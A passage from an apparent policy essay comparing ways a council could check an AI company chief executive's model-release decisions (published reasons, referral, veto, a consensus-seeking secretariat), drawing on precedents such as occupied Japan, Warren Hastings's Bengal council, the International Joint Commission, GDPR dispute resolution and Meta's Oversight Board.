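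*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baird, 2026) proposed extending referral to rules. The secretaries of State, Defense and Energy could each send the Review Board a draft rule, the board would normally vote within 30 days, and Commerce would have to start work on any rule that won a majority. This would let the other departments force action as well as contest it, but somebody would still have to make sure Commerce finished the work.

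### A standstill in occupied Japan

The closest historical precedent for a council that can refer a disagreement to a higher authority comes from the occupation of Japan after the Second World War, which General Douglas MacArthur ran as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow to set up two bodies to oversee it. The Far Eastern Commission, with eleven member countries, would make policy from Washington. The Allied Council for Japan would sit in Tokyo and advise MacArthur. It had four members, one each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and one for Britain, Australia, New Zealand and India together.

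On most subjects, MacArthur had only to consult the Council before issuing important orders, if circumstances allowed, and his decision was final. The agreement made three exceptions: a change in the system of Allied control, a fundamental change in Japan's constitution, and a change of the Japanese government as a whole. If he was carrying out the Commission's policy on one of these and even one Council member disagreed, he had to withhold his orders until the Commission agreed.

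On paper this was a very strong form of referral. One objector could trigger it, the standstill was automatic and there was no deadline. The Commission could act only with a majority that included the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet member could therefore object in Tokyo and his government could then withhold its agreement in Washington indefinitely, which gave the Soviet Union something very close to a veto on the three subjects.

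In practice the clause hardly constrained MacArthur. The best example is Japan's new constitution, which was plainly a fundamental change. MacArthur's staff wrote a draft in about a week and gave it to Japanese ministers on 13 February 1946. The Commission first met on 26 February. The Japanese government published a revised version as its own proposal on 6 March, and the Council first met on 5 April. By then the main choices had been made. Because the constitution formally came from the Japanese government and parliament, MacArthur also had no order to withhold. The Commission protested and won some amendments to his staff's text, including a requirement that ministers be civilians.

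Another reason was that most of what MacArthur did, from land reform to removing wartime leaders from office, fell outside the three subjects. The United States could also block any policy it disliked in the Commission, and it could send MacArthur interim instructions on most kinds of urgent matter while the Commission argued, so deadlock there usually left him free to carry on. He or his deputy chaired the Council, and he told its members at their first meeting that their job was to advise. As relations with the Soviet Union worsened, the Americans increasingly treated the meetings as a venue for Soviet propaganda.

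The Council probably had the most influence when it acted as an ordinary advisory body. In 1946 its Commonwealth member, the Australian William Macmahon Ball, proposed a plan for land reform, and MacArthur's headquarters adopted much of the plan although no clause required it to.

MacArthur's standstill covered only orders, so it did not stop a decision that reached the same result without one. If a company's rule says only that the chief executive may not "release" a model during a referral, she may be able to call the launch a preview or let a partner company sell access to it. Drafters should therefore prohibit the outcome itself, whoever brings it about. Unlike the Commission, the higher authority also has to exist and be ready to meet before the first dispute.

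### Governors who had to write to London

British colonial governors worked under a milder rule. A governor usually had an executive council, at first made up mainly of senior officials, which he had to consult on important business. Under the Royal Instructions that the Crown issued for Hong Kong in 1917, for example, the governor could act against his council's advice if he thought it right, but he then had to report the matter fully to the Crown, with his reasons, at the first convenient opportunity. In practice, he wrote to the Colonial Office in London. Any council member could insist that the minutes record his own advice at length.

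This went further than publishing reasons, because the reader in London could reverse the policy or recall the governor. But there was no standstill, so a governor could act first and send his explanation by the next ship. By the time London replied, it might be too late to undo what he had done. This kind of reporting duty works best for reversible decisions, so it is a poor fit for publishing a model's weights.

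The governor also controlled much of what reached the council. Only he could put questions to the members, and he could skip consultation if a matter was too urgent or too trivial, or if consulting would seriously harm the Crown's interests. But if he refused a member's written request to raise a question, the member could have both the request and the refusal recorded. A company could easily copy this simple safeguard against a decision-maker who avoids asking for advice.

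Governors seem to have rarely overridden the council openly. The reporting duty probably does not explain this, since many of the council's members worked for the governor and disagreeing could have hurt their careers. Hong Kong still has an executive council. Its Basic Law, in force since 1997, requires the territory's leader to record specific reasons for rejecting a majority opinion but not to send them to anyone, whereas the governor had to report to a superior.

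### Will decision-makers pass on the hard choices?

If the directors will settle any serious dispute, a chief executive may stop trying to settle disputes herself. She can propose something rash, wait for the council to object and let the directors take the blame for the result. Officials who fear mistakes do push decisions upwards, and the reports about Kessler's desk suggest how badly this can slow an organisation.

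But appeals by departments did not cause that backlog of applications. In the formal procedure, the Operating Committee's chair has to decide before anyone can appeal, and more than nine in ten of her cases end with her decision. Clinton's order also lets the Secretary of Commerce take licence matters to the Review Board without waiting for an appeal, but a company could leave that option out. The chief executive would have to commit to a decision in writing, and only the council could refer it. The directors would also see how often she brought them disputes she should have settled, and could hold it against her.

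### Will members use referral as a threat?

A department that can delay a licence can use that power in negotiations. Representative Susan Wild, who supported McCormick's bill, told the House that any one of the four departments could block a licence by escalating the case. In the etching machine example, Defense's appeals add up to 37 days between the chair's decision and the last date for writing to the President. The manufacturer might lose its customer in that time. If Defense threatens to appeal unless the licence carries extra conditions, Commerce may therefore agree to them even though Defense would lose the appeal.

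The referral rule is meant to allow some bargaining. If the six council members say they will go to the directors unless the chief executive finishes two tests, and she finishes them, the company has probably made a better decision without involving the directors. Bargaining becomes a problem when members demand something unrelated to their objection, or threaten an appeal they know to be worthless.

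The American rules discourage such threats. An appeal to the Advisory Committee or the Review Board has to cite a legal basis. A senior official must sign an appeal to the Advisory Committee, and the head of the department must sign an appeal to the Review Board or a letter to the President. A Secretary of Defense will not want to sign many weak letters to the President. The short deadlines also limit the delay an appeal can cause, if people respect them. Only 45 cases rose above the Operating Committee in 2023, so departments do not appeal automatically. We cannot tell from that figure how many threats succeeded, though, because a successful threat ends in agreement and nobody counts it.

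Requiring a majority to trigger a referral gives some further protection. One stubborn member of a nine-member council cannot threaten a referral unless four colleagues side with her in two recorded votes. A group of five could still abuse the power. The best safeguard against that is probably a quick ruling, since threatening a delay of ten days gives much less leverage than threatening one of three months.

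### Will the higher authority know enough?

The President of the United States presumably knows less about etching machines than the officials on the Operating Committee do. Company directors may know little about safety testing, and they meet for a few hours at a time. Referring a dispute upwards can move the decision from nine people who have read the results to a dozen who have read only a summary.

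This objection is harder to answer than the other two. Part of the reply is that the directors do not have to repeat the council's work. By the time a dispute reaches them, both sides have set out their positions and much of the disagreement may have been resolved. The remaining question is often one of judgement rather than technical fact. Suppose everyone accepts that a test will take six more weeks and has perhaps a one in twenty chance of finding something serious. The directors are as well placed as anyone in the company to decide whether that chance justifies the delay. Kim describes a similar division between civil servants who apply the rules and political appointees who deal with cases that the rules do not settle.

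The reply fails when the dispute is technical. If the six think a test was badly designed and the chief executive's staff think it was sound, the directors can do little but decide whom to trust, and they may well trust the person they appointed. They then need their own expert, chosen by neither side, or the referral should go to a body that already has the expertise. Judging how well higher authorities decide the disputes they receive requires separate evidence.

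At the least, the directors should get the council's objection and the chief executive's answer in full, not a summary written by her staff. One of the six should be in the room to answer questions.

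## The case for a veto

Under a referral rule, the six members who oppose the release need the directors to agree with them. If the directors want the revenue as much as the chief executive does, the six will probably lose, however good their evidence is. People who favour a veto want the council to be able to stop the release without the directors' agreement.

### Power at the point of decision

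*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that recommendations and voluntary frameworks consistently fail to constrain "motivated actors", decision-makers who have a strong reason not to listen. A chief executive who is unsure whether a test matters may change her mind when six experts tell her that it does, but she may not if she has promised investors a launch this quarter. "Consistently" is too strong, since officials and expert committees do sometimes change decisions, but a council needs power most when persuasion has failed.

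Sahoo and colleagues write about AI research that armies might use, but much of their reasoning also applies to companies releasing models. When many people share responsibility, each can say that somebody else should have stopped the work. An ethics review can also produce a lot of documentation that reassures everyone without changing the decision.

A formula illustrates the point about shared responsibility. If *n* people share responsibility and *α* is the probability of coordination per person, the fraction that anyone can enforce is *α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With the default values of six people and a probability of 0.95, the fraction is about 13%. With a veto it is 100%, but only because that value is assumed, so the model is a restatement of the argument and doesn't test it.

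They also argue that anyone who holds back loses ground to rivals who do not. A veto inside one company doesn't solve that problem, because its competitors can still release their models. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that funders could require vetoes at every institution they support, but no single funder has that power over the AI companies.

Sahoo and colleagues' best precedent is the *institutional review board*, a committee that American institutions must have if they take federal money for research on people. The rules followed the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A study cannot begin without the board's approval, and the institution's managers cannot overrule a refusal. Sahoo and colleagues credit these boards with reducing abuses, although changes in law and medical attitudes must have helped.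 They concede that the boards vary in quality and that an institution can gain undue influence over its own board.

Their nuclear example is weaker. The International Atomic Energy Agency can find that a country has broken its commitments and report it to the UN Security Council, but that is a referral, not a veto. As they acknowledge, a permanent member of the Security Council can then use its own veto to protect itself or an ally.

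Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, want AI companies to create independent bodies that can make some binding decisions and publish their reasons. They draw on their experience as members of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up, and recommend something close to their own institution. Irrevocable funding and fixed terms would stop a company from punishing members for an unwelcome ruling. They would clearly separate binding decisions from advice and make the company respond publicly to both.

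### Who can block, and for how long

A veto on a nine-member council could require one objection, a majority of five, or a supermajority of perhaps six or seven. If any one member can block a release, the most worried member decides how much risk the company takes. A supermajority requirement protects the chief executive from being overruled by a close vote.

Drafters have to be careful with the word "supermajority", because it can also describe the votes needed to *approve* a release. If six of the nine members must approve, four objectors can block the release. In general, if *k* of *n* members must approve, *n* − *k* + 1 can block.

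The same choice determines what happens when members are absent. Suppose three of the nine miss the meeting and the others split 3 to 3. The company cannot go ahead if the release needs five approvals, but it can if a veto needs five objections. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2000) calculates that when a third of a body's members are away, a majority of the full membership amounts to three quarters of those present. He reports that the European Parliament's leaders concentrated votes on Wednesdays because amendments that most members wanted were failing because of absences.

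Vetoes also differ in how long they last. An absolute veto holds until the proposal changes or the objectors give way. Britain's House of Lords has a suspensive veto, so it can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them permanently. The American president's veto falls between the two, since two thirds of both houses of Congress can override it. OpenAI has given a committee of its directors power to delay a release.

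The force of a suspensive veto depends on the consequences of the delay. Sixty days may be long enough to finish a test, but also long enough to lose a lead over a competitor.

### Why an extra veto never widens the choice

Tsebelis defines a *veto player* as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo, meaning the state of affairs if nobody acts. Each player accepts only the changes that it prefers to the status quo. If *W*₁ is the set of changes that the first player accepts, *W*₂ the set that the second accepts, and so on, the changes able to pass are those in every set:

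*W* = *W*₁ ∩ *W*₂ ∩ … ∩ *W*ₙ

Adding a veto player adds one more set to the intersection. *W* can then shrink or stay the same, but it cannot grow.

Suppose a company is deciding what share of customers should get the new model, and none have it now. The chief executive's ideal is 100% and the council's is 20%. For simplicity, treat the council as one person, and assume each side prefers whichever outcome is closer to its ideal. The council therefore accepts anything below 40%, because 40% is as far from 20% as zero is. The chief executive accepts any release, so every figure between zero and 40% can pass.

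Now the company gives a veto to a security committee whose ideal is 10%. The committee accepts only figures below 20%, which halves the range that everyone can agree on. If its ideal had been 60%, the range would not have changed, because the committee would have accepted everything that the other two could agree on. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". So the number of vetoes matters less than how far apart their holders' ideals are. Seven like-minded committees would block little more than one of them would alone, though they would waste a lot of time.

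This result gives the range of changes that could pass. Who writes the proposal affects which one does. If the chief executive writes it and the council can only accept or reject it, she can get just under 40%, even though the council would have chosen 20%. Tsebelis finds that whoever makes the offer in a legislature has the same advantage. A veto therefore leaves her considerable power, which partly answers the fear that the council would run the company.

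The European Union offers a rough test of the theory. Its governments customarily decided unanimously in the Council of Ministers, which gave each of them a veto. The Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting in 1987. Tsebelis notes that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and that Europe completed its single market within five years. The governments clearly wanted a single market by then, so the voting rule was not the only cause.

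### A veto protects whatever is already happening

Tsebelis does not claim that making change harder is good or bad. People who like the status quo will want it to be hard to change, and people who dislike it will not. He calls this a tautology and is surprised by how often people ignore it.

For frontier AI, the status quo differs from one decision to the next. Blocking a release keeps the model inside the company, blocking a pause keeps training running, and blocking a restart keeps training stopped. A veto therefore needs to be drafted as carefully as a standstill. A veto meant to ensure caution should cover training, internal use, release and restarts, but leave the chief executive free to pause without the council's permission.

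Even after a veto blocks a model's release, the company can keep using the model for its own research, unless the rule also covers internal use.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a scheme in which countries would govern AI through a device in each AI chip that enforces agreed rules. Every one of a small group of major states would have to sign any change to those rules. Because any of them could refuse a new restriction, the state least concerned about the risks would largely set the level of caution for everyone, though changing the default would reverse the veto's effect.

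If each set of rules expires after three months and the chips lock down unless a new set arrives, any state could stop the chips by withholding its signature, and could demand concessions in return for signing. Aarne and Petrie's basic design prevents this by letting a majority extend the existing rules. They also consider keeping this veto, so that AI development can continue only while all the major powers consent.

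### The council that outvoted Warren Hastings

In Bengal, Britain gave a council more power than a veto. The Regulating Act of 1773 made Warren Hastings governor-general of the territory, which the East India Company ruled, and gave him a council of four. The five men decided by majority, so three councillors could outvote him, and Hastings had an extra vote only to break a tie. John Clavering, George Monson and Philip Francis arrived from England in October 1774 and soon began voting together against him. The fourth councillor, Richard Barwell, who already worked for the Company in Bengal, sided with Hastings.

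For nearly two years the three controlled the government. They condemned a war that Hastings had supported against the Rohillas, recalled his representative from the neighbouring state of Awadh and pursued accusations of bribery against him. Anyone who could settle the quarrel was in London, and a letter took months to get there. Monson's death in September 1776 left the votes level, and Hastings regained control through his casting vote. The bad feeling continued, and in 1780 Hastings wounded Francis in a duel.

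In 1786 Parliament allowed the governor-general to override his council in important cases, on his own responsibility. Lord Cornwallis, who took office that year, had insisted on this power before accepting the post.

Bengal is a strong warning against letting a council govern in someone else's name, but a poor test of a veto, because the majority could give orders as well as block them. With only a veto, the three could have stopped Hastings from starting another war but could not have recalled his representative. They may also have been right about some of his conduct. The House of Commons later impeached him on charges that included corruption, although the Lords acquitted him in 1795.

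The length of the deadlock is more relevant to a company. The same three people opposed one man on almost everything, and under the rules only a death or a letter to London could end it. A company's directors could meet within days if the rule let someone call them in.

### Where Meta's Oversight Board can bind the company

Meta's Oversight Board has binding power over individual posts but not over policy. The Board recently overturned Meta's decision to leave up a fake video of a local politician, finding that it contained hate speech against refugees (*AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). According to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026), Meta then said it would remove the video. Meta had 60 days to respond to the Board's recommendations for changing its rules on AI-generated content, but could reject them.

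Yoshino and Lemos report that the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. They add that, by the Board's count, Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Writing for Meta, Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the company had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, confirms that Meta has kept its promise to obey the binding rulings.

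The Board's review describes the recommendations in the 75% figure as "implemented", but that may not mean Meta completed them all in response to the Board. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* reached a similar figure, 74% of 317, by including work in progress and work that Meta said it was already doing. An appendix that Meta published for the second half of 2025 gives the status of 89 recommendations.

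| Subject of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |

These are fewer than a third of all the recommendations, so they don't give an overall completion rate. But only 6 of the 43 on policy were complete.

In 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and cut back its automatic scanning for less serious violations. The Oversight Board could not block the overhaul but issued 17 recommendations about it, as reported in The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). In October 2026 the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a public statement, which takes no formal power to do, prompted by Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere.

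Meta therefore gave the Board binding power over decisions that hardly affect its business, since each concerns one of the billions of items its users post every day. Releasing a frontier model is much closer to changing a policy, because a single decision can affect millions of people and a great deal of revenue. The Board's record is good evidence that a company will obey an outside body on small matters, but weak evidence that one would accept a binding veto over its main product.

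Meta's Oversight Board usually rules after a post has appeared. Meta can still take the post down, but a company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, so an AI council would need to use its veto before release.

### Making veto holders answer for a veto

Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block most resolutions alone. For decades, a member could use this absolute veto without facing the UN's wider membership. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, still cannot lift a veto. But since April 2022, *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (resolution 76/262) has required it to meet within ten working days of a veto to debate the situation, unless it is already holding an emergency session on it.

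An earlier proposal, launched by France and Mexico in 2015, asked permanent members to voluntarily refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity, as *G.A. Res. 76/262 on a Standing Mandate for a General Assembly Debate* (2023) explains.

United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, updated August 2026) lists 20 occasions on which permanent members have used the veto since the resolution. Russia cast a veto on 12 of them, four times with China, and the United States on the other eight. Three were in the rest of 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024, three in 2025 and one in 2026 by the end of August. The Assembly debated 14 of these cases under the resolution and took up the other six in emergency sessions. It did not adopt a resolution in any of the 14 debates.

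The debates may still have discouraged other vetoes, but the table would not show vetoes that were never cast. The yearly totals are weak evidence about deterrence too, because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza account for many of the vetoes. Supporters also value the debates for involving the UN's entire membership, which is why one speaker in UN News' *General Assembly debates Security Council’s rising veto use* (2024) called the new procedure a breakthrough.

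Advocates of vetoes argue that having to publish reasons won't stop a determined chief executive, but if that is right, it won't keep a determined council reasonable either. Requiring the council to publish its reasons is still worthwhile, because the chief executive can then see what she would have to change, but a company also needs some way to end a bad veto.

### Deadlock and capture

The most obvious objection to a veto is that neither side may give way. If the chief executive will not finish the extra tests and the six will not withdraw their objection, the model stays unreleased even if it is safe and useful. Tsebelis suggests that when a political system cannot produce change, judges or officials may make the decisions instead, or people may replace the government. A company might similarly bypass or abolish its council.

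Capture is harder to detect. Sahoo and colleagues warn that hostile actors could take over a body with a veto. In a company, members with ties to a competitor might block releases for bad reasons. It seems more likely, though, that the company would appoint friends who never block anything. It could then point to the council's veto whenever anyone complained, and outsiders might trust its releases more than they should.

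Yoshino and Lemos recommend secure funding and fixed terms, which make it harder for the company to put pressure on sitting members. These protections do less to prevent bad initial appointments, and they make a captured council harder to remove. Yoshino and Lemos would also have the council control its own membership, but this keeps the company's friends out only if the first members are independent.

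Supporters of vetoes reply that the power can be narrow. Sahoo and colleagues want defined triggers, collective decisions, a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. In the example, the rule might cover only the publication of weights and the release of models that have not completed a listed safety test. The six would have to name the missing test and say what result would satisfy them. Their veto would lapse after thirty days unless five members voted to renew it, and the chief executive could appeal to the directors at any time.

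Those limits address much of the worry about deadlock, but they also make the veto very similar to a referral with a standstill. The main difference is that under a referral rule the six must convince the directors to stop the release, while under a veto with an appeal the chief executive must convince them to allow it. If the directors tie or never meet, the release stays blocked for as long as five members keep renewing the veto.

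That difference seems worth having when the company plans to publish a model's weights, but much less so when it could switch the model off later.

If a veto expires after sixty days and the release then goes ahead automatically, a chief executive who never intended to run the missing tests only has to wait. It would be safer to refer the dispute to the directors when the veto expires.

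## The case for a secretariat that seeks agreement first

Published reasons, referral and vetoes are all used after the council has voted against the chief executive. A consultative secretariat starts work weeks earlier and tries to prevent such a vote.

The argument for such a secretariat is that many disagreements are really about evidence or wording. If six council members have read last month's draft of a test report and the other three have read the final version, they may well vote differently, and a rule about who prevails will not help them. Or the six may refuse to endorse a statement that the model "is safe" but accept one that the tests finished so far found no serious danger. Staff can often sort out such problems in a few days, but this gets harder after a recorded vote, because members then have to change their minds in front of each other.

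A secretariat has much less to offer when everyone accepts the facts and some members will simply tolerate more risk than others.

### What the staff do before a vote

In the example, the work might go like this.

1. *Joint fact-finding.* Two council members and two of the company's testers agree which tests matter, how to run them and what result would count as a failure. They do this before they see any results.

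2. *Private soundings.* The staff talk to each member alone. They learn that four of the six worry about a single test, and that the other two object mainly to a claim in the launch announcement.

3. *Circulated drafts.* The staff write a proposal, such as a limited release while the test continues. Everyone comments in writing, and the staff revise it.

4. *A list of remaining differences.* For each point still in dispute, the list gives both positions and the evidence that would change either side's mind.

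5. *A vote or a referral.* The council votes on what is left. If most members still object, the directors receive the list.

### A century of shared rivers

Canada and the United States have handled disputes over their shared lakes and rivers in roughly this way since a 1909 treaty. The treaty created the International Joint Commission, which has three commissioners from each country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Joint Commission (IJC)* (2026), the commission supervises 19 expert boards, studies and committees. It approves or refuses dams and other works that affect water levels across the border. It also advises the two governments on questions they send it, and they may ignore that advice.

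The boards do most of the fact-finding. Schornack and Nevin explain in *The International Joint Commission* that each board has equal numbers of members from the two countries. Most members work for their governments but serve as individual experts. They agree on what to measure, how, and for how long, so the commissioners start from the same facts. Staff from both national offices work with the boards to build agreement. Schornack, who then chaired the American side, wrote that in his experience the commission never voted and instead talked until everyone agreed.

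Six commissioners can split evenly. The treaty, reprinted in *The First Century of the International Joint Commission*, handles ties differently for each kind of question.

| Question before the commission | What happens after a 3 to 3 split |
|---|---|
| Approval of a dam or similar works | Each side reports to its own government, and the governments must try to agree |
| A request for advice | Each side reports to its own government |
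| A dispute that both governments have sent for a binding decision | An umpire decides |

By Schornack and Nevin's count, the commission had divided along national lines only twice in more than 118 cases. In every other case it decided, at least four of the six commissioners signed, including at least one from each country. Both splits came from the same dispute over how to share the St. Mary and Milk rivers and two nearby rivers. In 1927 the United States asked the commission to reopen its order on the St. Mary and Milk, and the Canadian commissioners refused. The commission split again over the other two rivers after a request in 1948.

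That is an impressive record, though the person reporting it was running the commission, and the governments had some control over which disputes reached it. Schornack and Nevin mention that the governments sometimes set up other bodies to arbitrate or settled matters by exchanging diplomatic notes. As of 2019 the governments had never asked the commission for a binding decision, so no umpire had ever ruled. Geography also encourages cooperation, because some rivers flow north and others south, and a country that behaves badly upstream can expect the same treatment somewhere else. The chief executive and her council don't have this incentive to be reasonable.

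### Six years on one report

In 2012 the International Joint Commission asked its health advisers to study selenium, a pollutant washing out of coal mines in British Columbia and down a river into Montana. Six years later no version of the report had a majority. Two American commissioners complained to the State Department that their Canadian colleagues preferred an earlier text that was weak on the damage from the mines (International Joint Commission, 2018). The Americans would not sign a report without the latest data. This is the American side's account of the deadlock.

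Lavoie (2018), in *Canada, US Governments Watching, But Not Intervening, in Coal Mine Pollution Controversy*, reported that the State Department had no plans to step in to settle the commissioners' disagreement and that both governments were urging them to work it out. The study was the commission's own idea, so the treaty's rules for ties apparently did not apply.

The commission later wrote to the Canadian prime minister and the American president about the pollution, and in March 2024 their governments formally asked it to investigate. The study board's final report is due on 9 December 2026, according to the International Joint Commission's *Extension Granted to International Elk-Kootenai/y Watershed Study Board*. An American government shutdown and a public-sector labour dispute in British Columbia caused the latest postponement, but by the due date fourteen years will have passed since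 the commissioners first asked for a study.

### How Europe's privacy regulators agree on a draft

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also relies on consultation, but a vote can settle disagreements. Each member country has a data protection authority. When a company's conduct affects people in several countries, the authority where the company has its main European base leads the case. Article 60 sets out how the lead authority must consult the others, and Article 65 covers what happens if they cannot agree.

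1. The lead authority investigates and sends the other authorities a draft decision.

2. They have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned" objection. An authority that says nothing counts as agreeing.

3. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.

4. If it rejects an objection, it must send the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit. The Board's secretariat drafts the ruling.

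5. The Board has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months if the case is complex. If it fails, a simple majority is enough during the next two weeks, and the chair breaks a tie.

The lead authority may not issue its decision while the Board is considering the dispute, and it must follow the Board's ruling. So the procedure has a trigger, a named recipient, a standstill, a deadline and a way to ensure a decision.

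Votes on disputes are very rare. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 1,299 Article 60 procedures begun in 2025 and 572 final decisions, but no binding rulings. The previous year had 982 procedures and no binding rulings either, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. That makes 2,281 procedures in two years without such a vote. Many of the draft decisions probably drew no objection, so the figure overstates how many disagreements consultation settled.

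The cases that went to a vote in earlier years were unusual. The Board's list of lawsuits includes challenges to seven Article 65 rulings from 2021 to 2023, and all seven rulings concerned WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or TikTok. Consultation seems to work well for ordinary complaints and less well when a very large company has a lot to lose. The release of a frontier model is closer to the second situation.

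In the WhatsApp case, trying to avoid a vote took much longer than the vote itself. Ireland's authority opened its investigation in December 2018 and circulated a draft decision two years later. Eight other authorities objected, and after about five months of argument the dispute went to the Board on 3 June 2021. The Board ruled on 28 July, less than eight weeks later, and Ireland issued the final decision on 2 September. As a result of the ruling, the fine rose from a proposed €30–50 million to €225 million.

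A new EU regulation is meant to start the consultation earlier. Mondaq's *Enhancing GDPR Enforcement* explains that the lead authority will have to send the others a summary of the key issues before it commits to a draft. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules* adds that authorities will share an electronic case file and can settle some complaints without the full procedure. Investigations have often taken years, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. The regulation will allow 12 months for simpler cases and 15 months for others, with an extension of up to 12 months for particularly complex ones. The Irish investigation of WhatsApp would have exceeded the 15-month limit but met the extended one. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes that the rules apply from 2 April 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether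 they work.

### Consulting thirty countries about AI

The closest example in AI is the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. He writes it with a team of independent experts, and national governments nominate most members of the panel that advises them.

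The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the original rules. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The secretariat collects the comments, coordinates the edits and works with the chair towards consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

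The January 2025 report followed these rules, the UK government (2025) says. Before the next one, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a page it updated in July 2025, still promised that the report could note dissenting views. The 2026 edition makes the panel's limited role very plain. It "provided technical feedback only", writes Bengio (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The announcement by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adds that the experts had full discretion over the content. (For the UN's scientific panel on AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a two-thirds vote where consensus failed.)

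This is a sensible way to write a report, because one person can finish it and nobody has to pretend to agree. But the report makes no policy recommendations, so a country loses little by accepting a paragraph it dislikes, whereas a company that accepts a bad test result may lose a product launch. The report is therefore good evidence that staff can assemble a shared account of the facts, but weaker evidence that they can settle a dispute about a release.

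### Is the agreement real?

The Board may be right that two years without a binding ruling show progress in building consensus, but there are other possible explanations. In 2025 the Board was a party to 15 court cases, most of them challenges to its binding rulings, and Ireland's authority had sued over three of those rulings. An authority that expects years of litigation may drop an objection it still believes in. Another may have missed the four-week deadline because it was short of staff, and silence legally counts as agreement.

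The same thing can happen on a council of nine. A member who hears from friendly staff that everybody else is content may not want to be the difficult one.

Defenders of consultation can reply that votes hide doubts too. A secretariat could also check its own work by asking each member for a written position before the soundings begin and again at the end, and the council would keep both. If all six objections disappeared without new evidence or a change to the plan, the directors should ask why.

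### Does everyone have to accept every sentence?

A text that needs everyone's consent can contain only what everyone accepts, for the same reason that an extra veto never widens the range of possible changes. In the selenium dispute, commissioners on either side of the question of whether to include the mines could hold up the whole report. Schornack and Nevin concede that agreement gets harder, and the result possibly weaker, with three or more parties, and a nine-member council and its chief executive make ten.

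The best reply is that a secretariat can seek agreement without requiring it. Bengio can overrule his panel, and the panel can record its dissent. A council could similarly publish the findings that most members support, along with the minority's objections in its own words. Staff might still weaken the text to avoid a dissenting footnote, but attaching the original, unedited results to the report would make that easier to spot.

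### How long can a company wait?

Schornack and Nevin count slowness among the commission's strengths because positions soften and new evidence arrives over several years. They admit that the question has sometimes gone away by the time the commission answers it. By their day, the commission usually finished within a year.

A year of talks is far too long for an AI company whose pauses last weeks. Slow talks, like a slow board, favour whichever side is content with the status quo.

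Starting early solves part of this. The staff can settle the test plan while the model is still in training, when nobody is losing sales. Once the results arrive, the staff might get ten working days to seek agreement before the council votes on any remaining disputes. The WhatsApp case suggests that a firm date for a vote adds little time compared with open-ended talks, and the selenium case shows what can happen without one.

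### Who controls the staff?

A secretariat has no vote, but it chooses the experts, writes the first draft and decides which objections go on the list of differences. Members who meet once a quarter will find it hard to notice what the secretariat has left out. The Board's secretariat led the drafting of 21 of its opinions in 2025 and contributed to eight more. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the AI Safety Report's secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, a body of the government that commissioned the report. This doesn't show that the staff steered the results, but an outsider would struggle to tell if they had.

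Independent experts can also give bad advice. In 1971 the United States and Canada asked the International Joint Commission how to make life easier for people in Point Roberts, an American community that residents can reach by land only through Canada. The commission's board proposed a large international park instead. The reaction was so hostile that the commission stopped work on the question in 1977 with the original problems unsolved. Having equal numbers of members from each country had not kept the board in touch with the people it was meant to help.

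The treaty addresses this problem by having each country appoint and pay its own secretary, with the two working jointly. In a company, the council could hire the head of its secretariat, and the chief executive could second a few staff. Any member should be able to add an item to the list of differences without the staff's approval.

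## What a majority vote tells the authority above

If the staff cannot reconcile the two sides and the council votes 6 to 3 against release, the directors have to decide how much weight to give the vote. People who favour advice without power tend to see six opinions that the chief executive has already heard, while those who favour referral or a veto think six objections out of nine make it likely that she is wrong. Which view is right is partly a question of probability.

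### Nine members who are usually right

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result, his *jury theorem*, in 1785. It assumes that a decision is either right or wrong, that each member judges it correctly with the same probability *p*, and that members err independently, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. If *p* is above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right.

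For nine members who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least five are right is

∑ C(9, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.90, adding up *k* = 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of nine. The council as a whole is then about as reliable as one expert who is right nine times in ten. If each member is right only 60% of the time, the figure drops to 73%.

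But 90% is an average over close and lopsided votes. The directors know the actual count and can do better by using it.

### Why the margin matters

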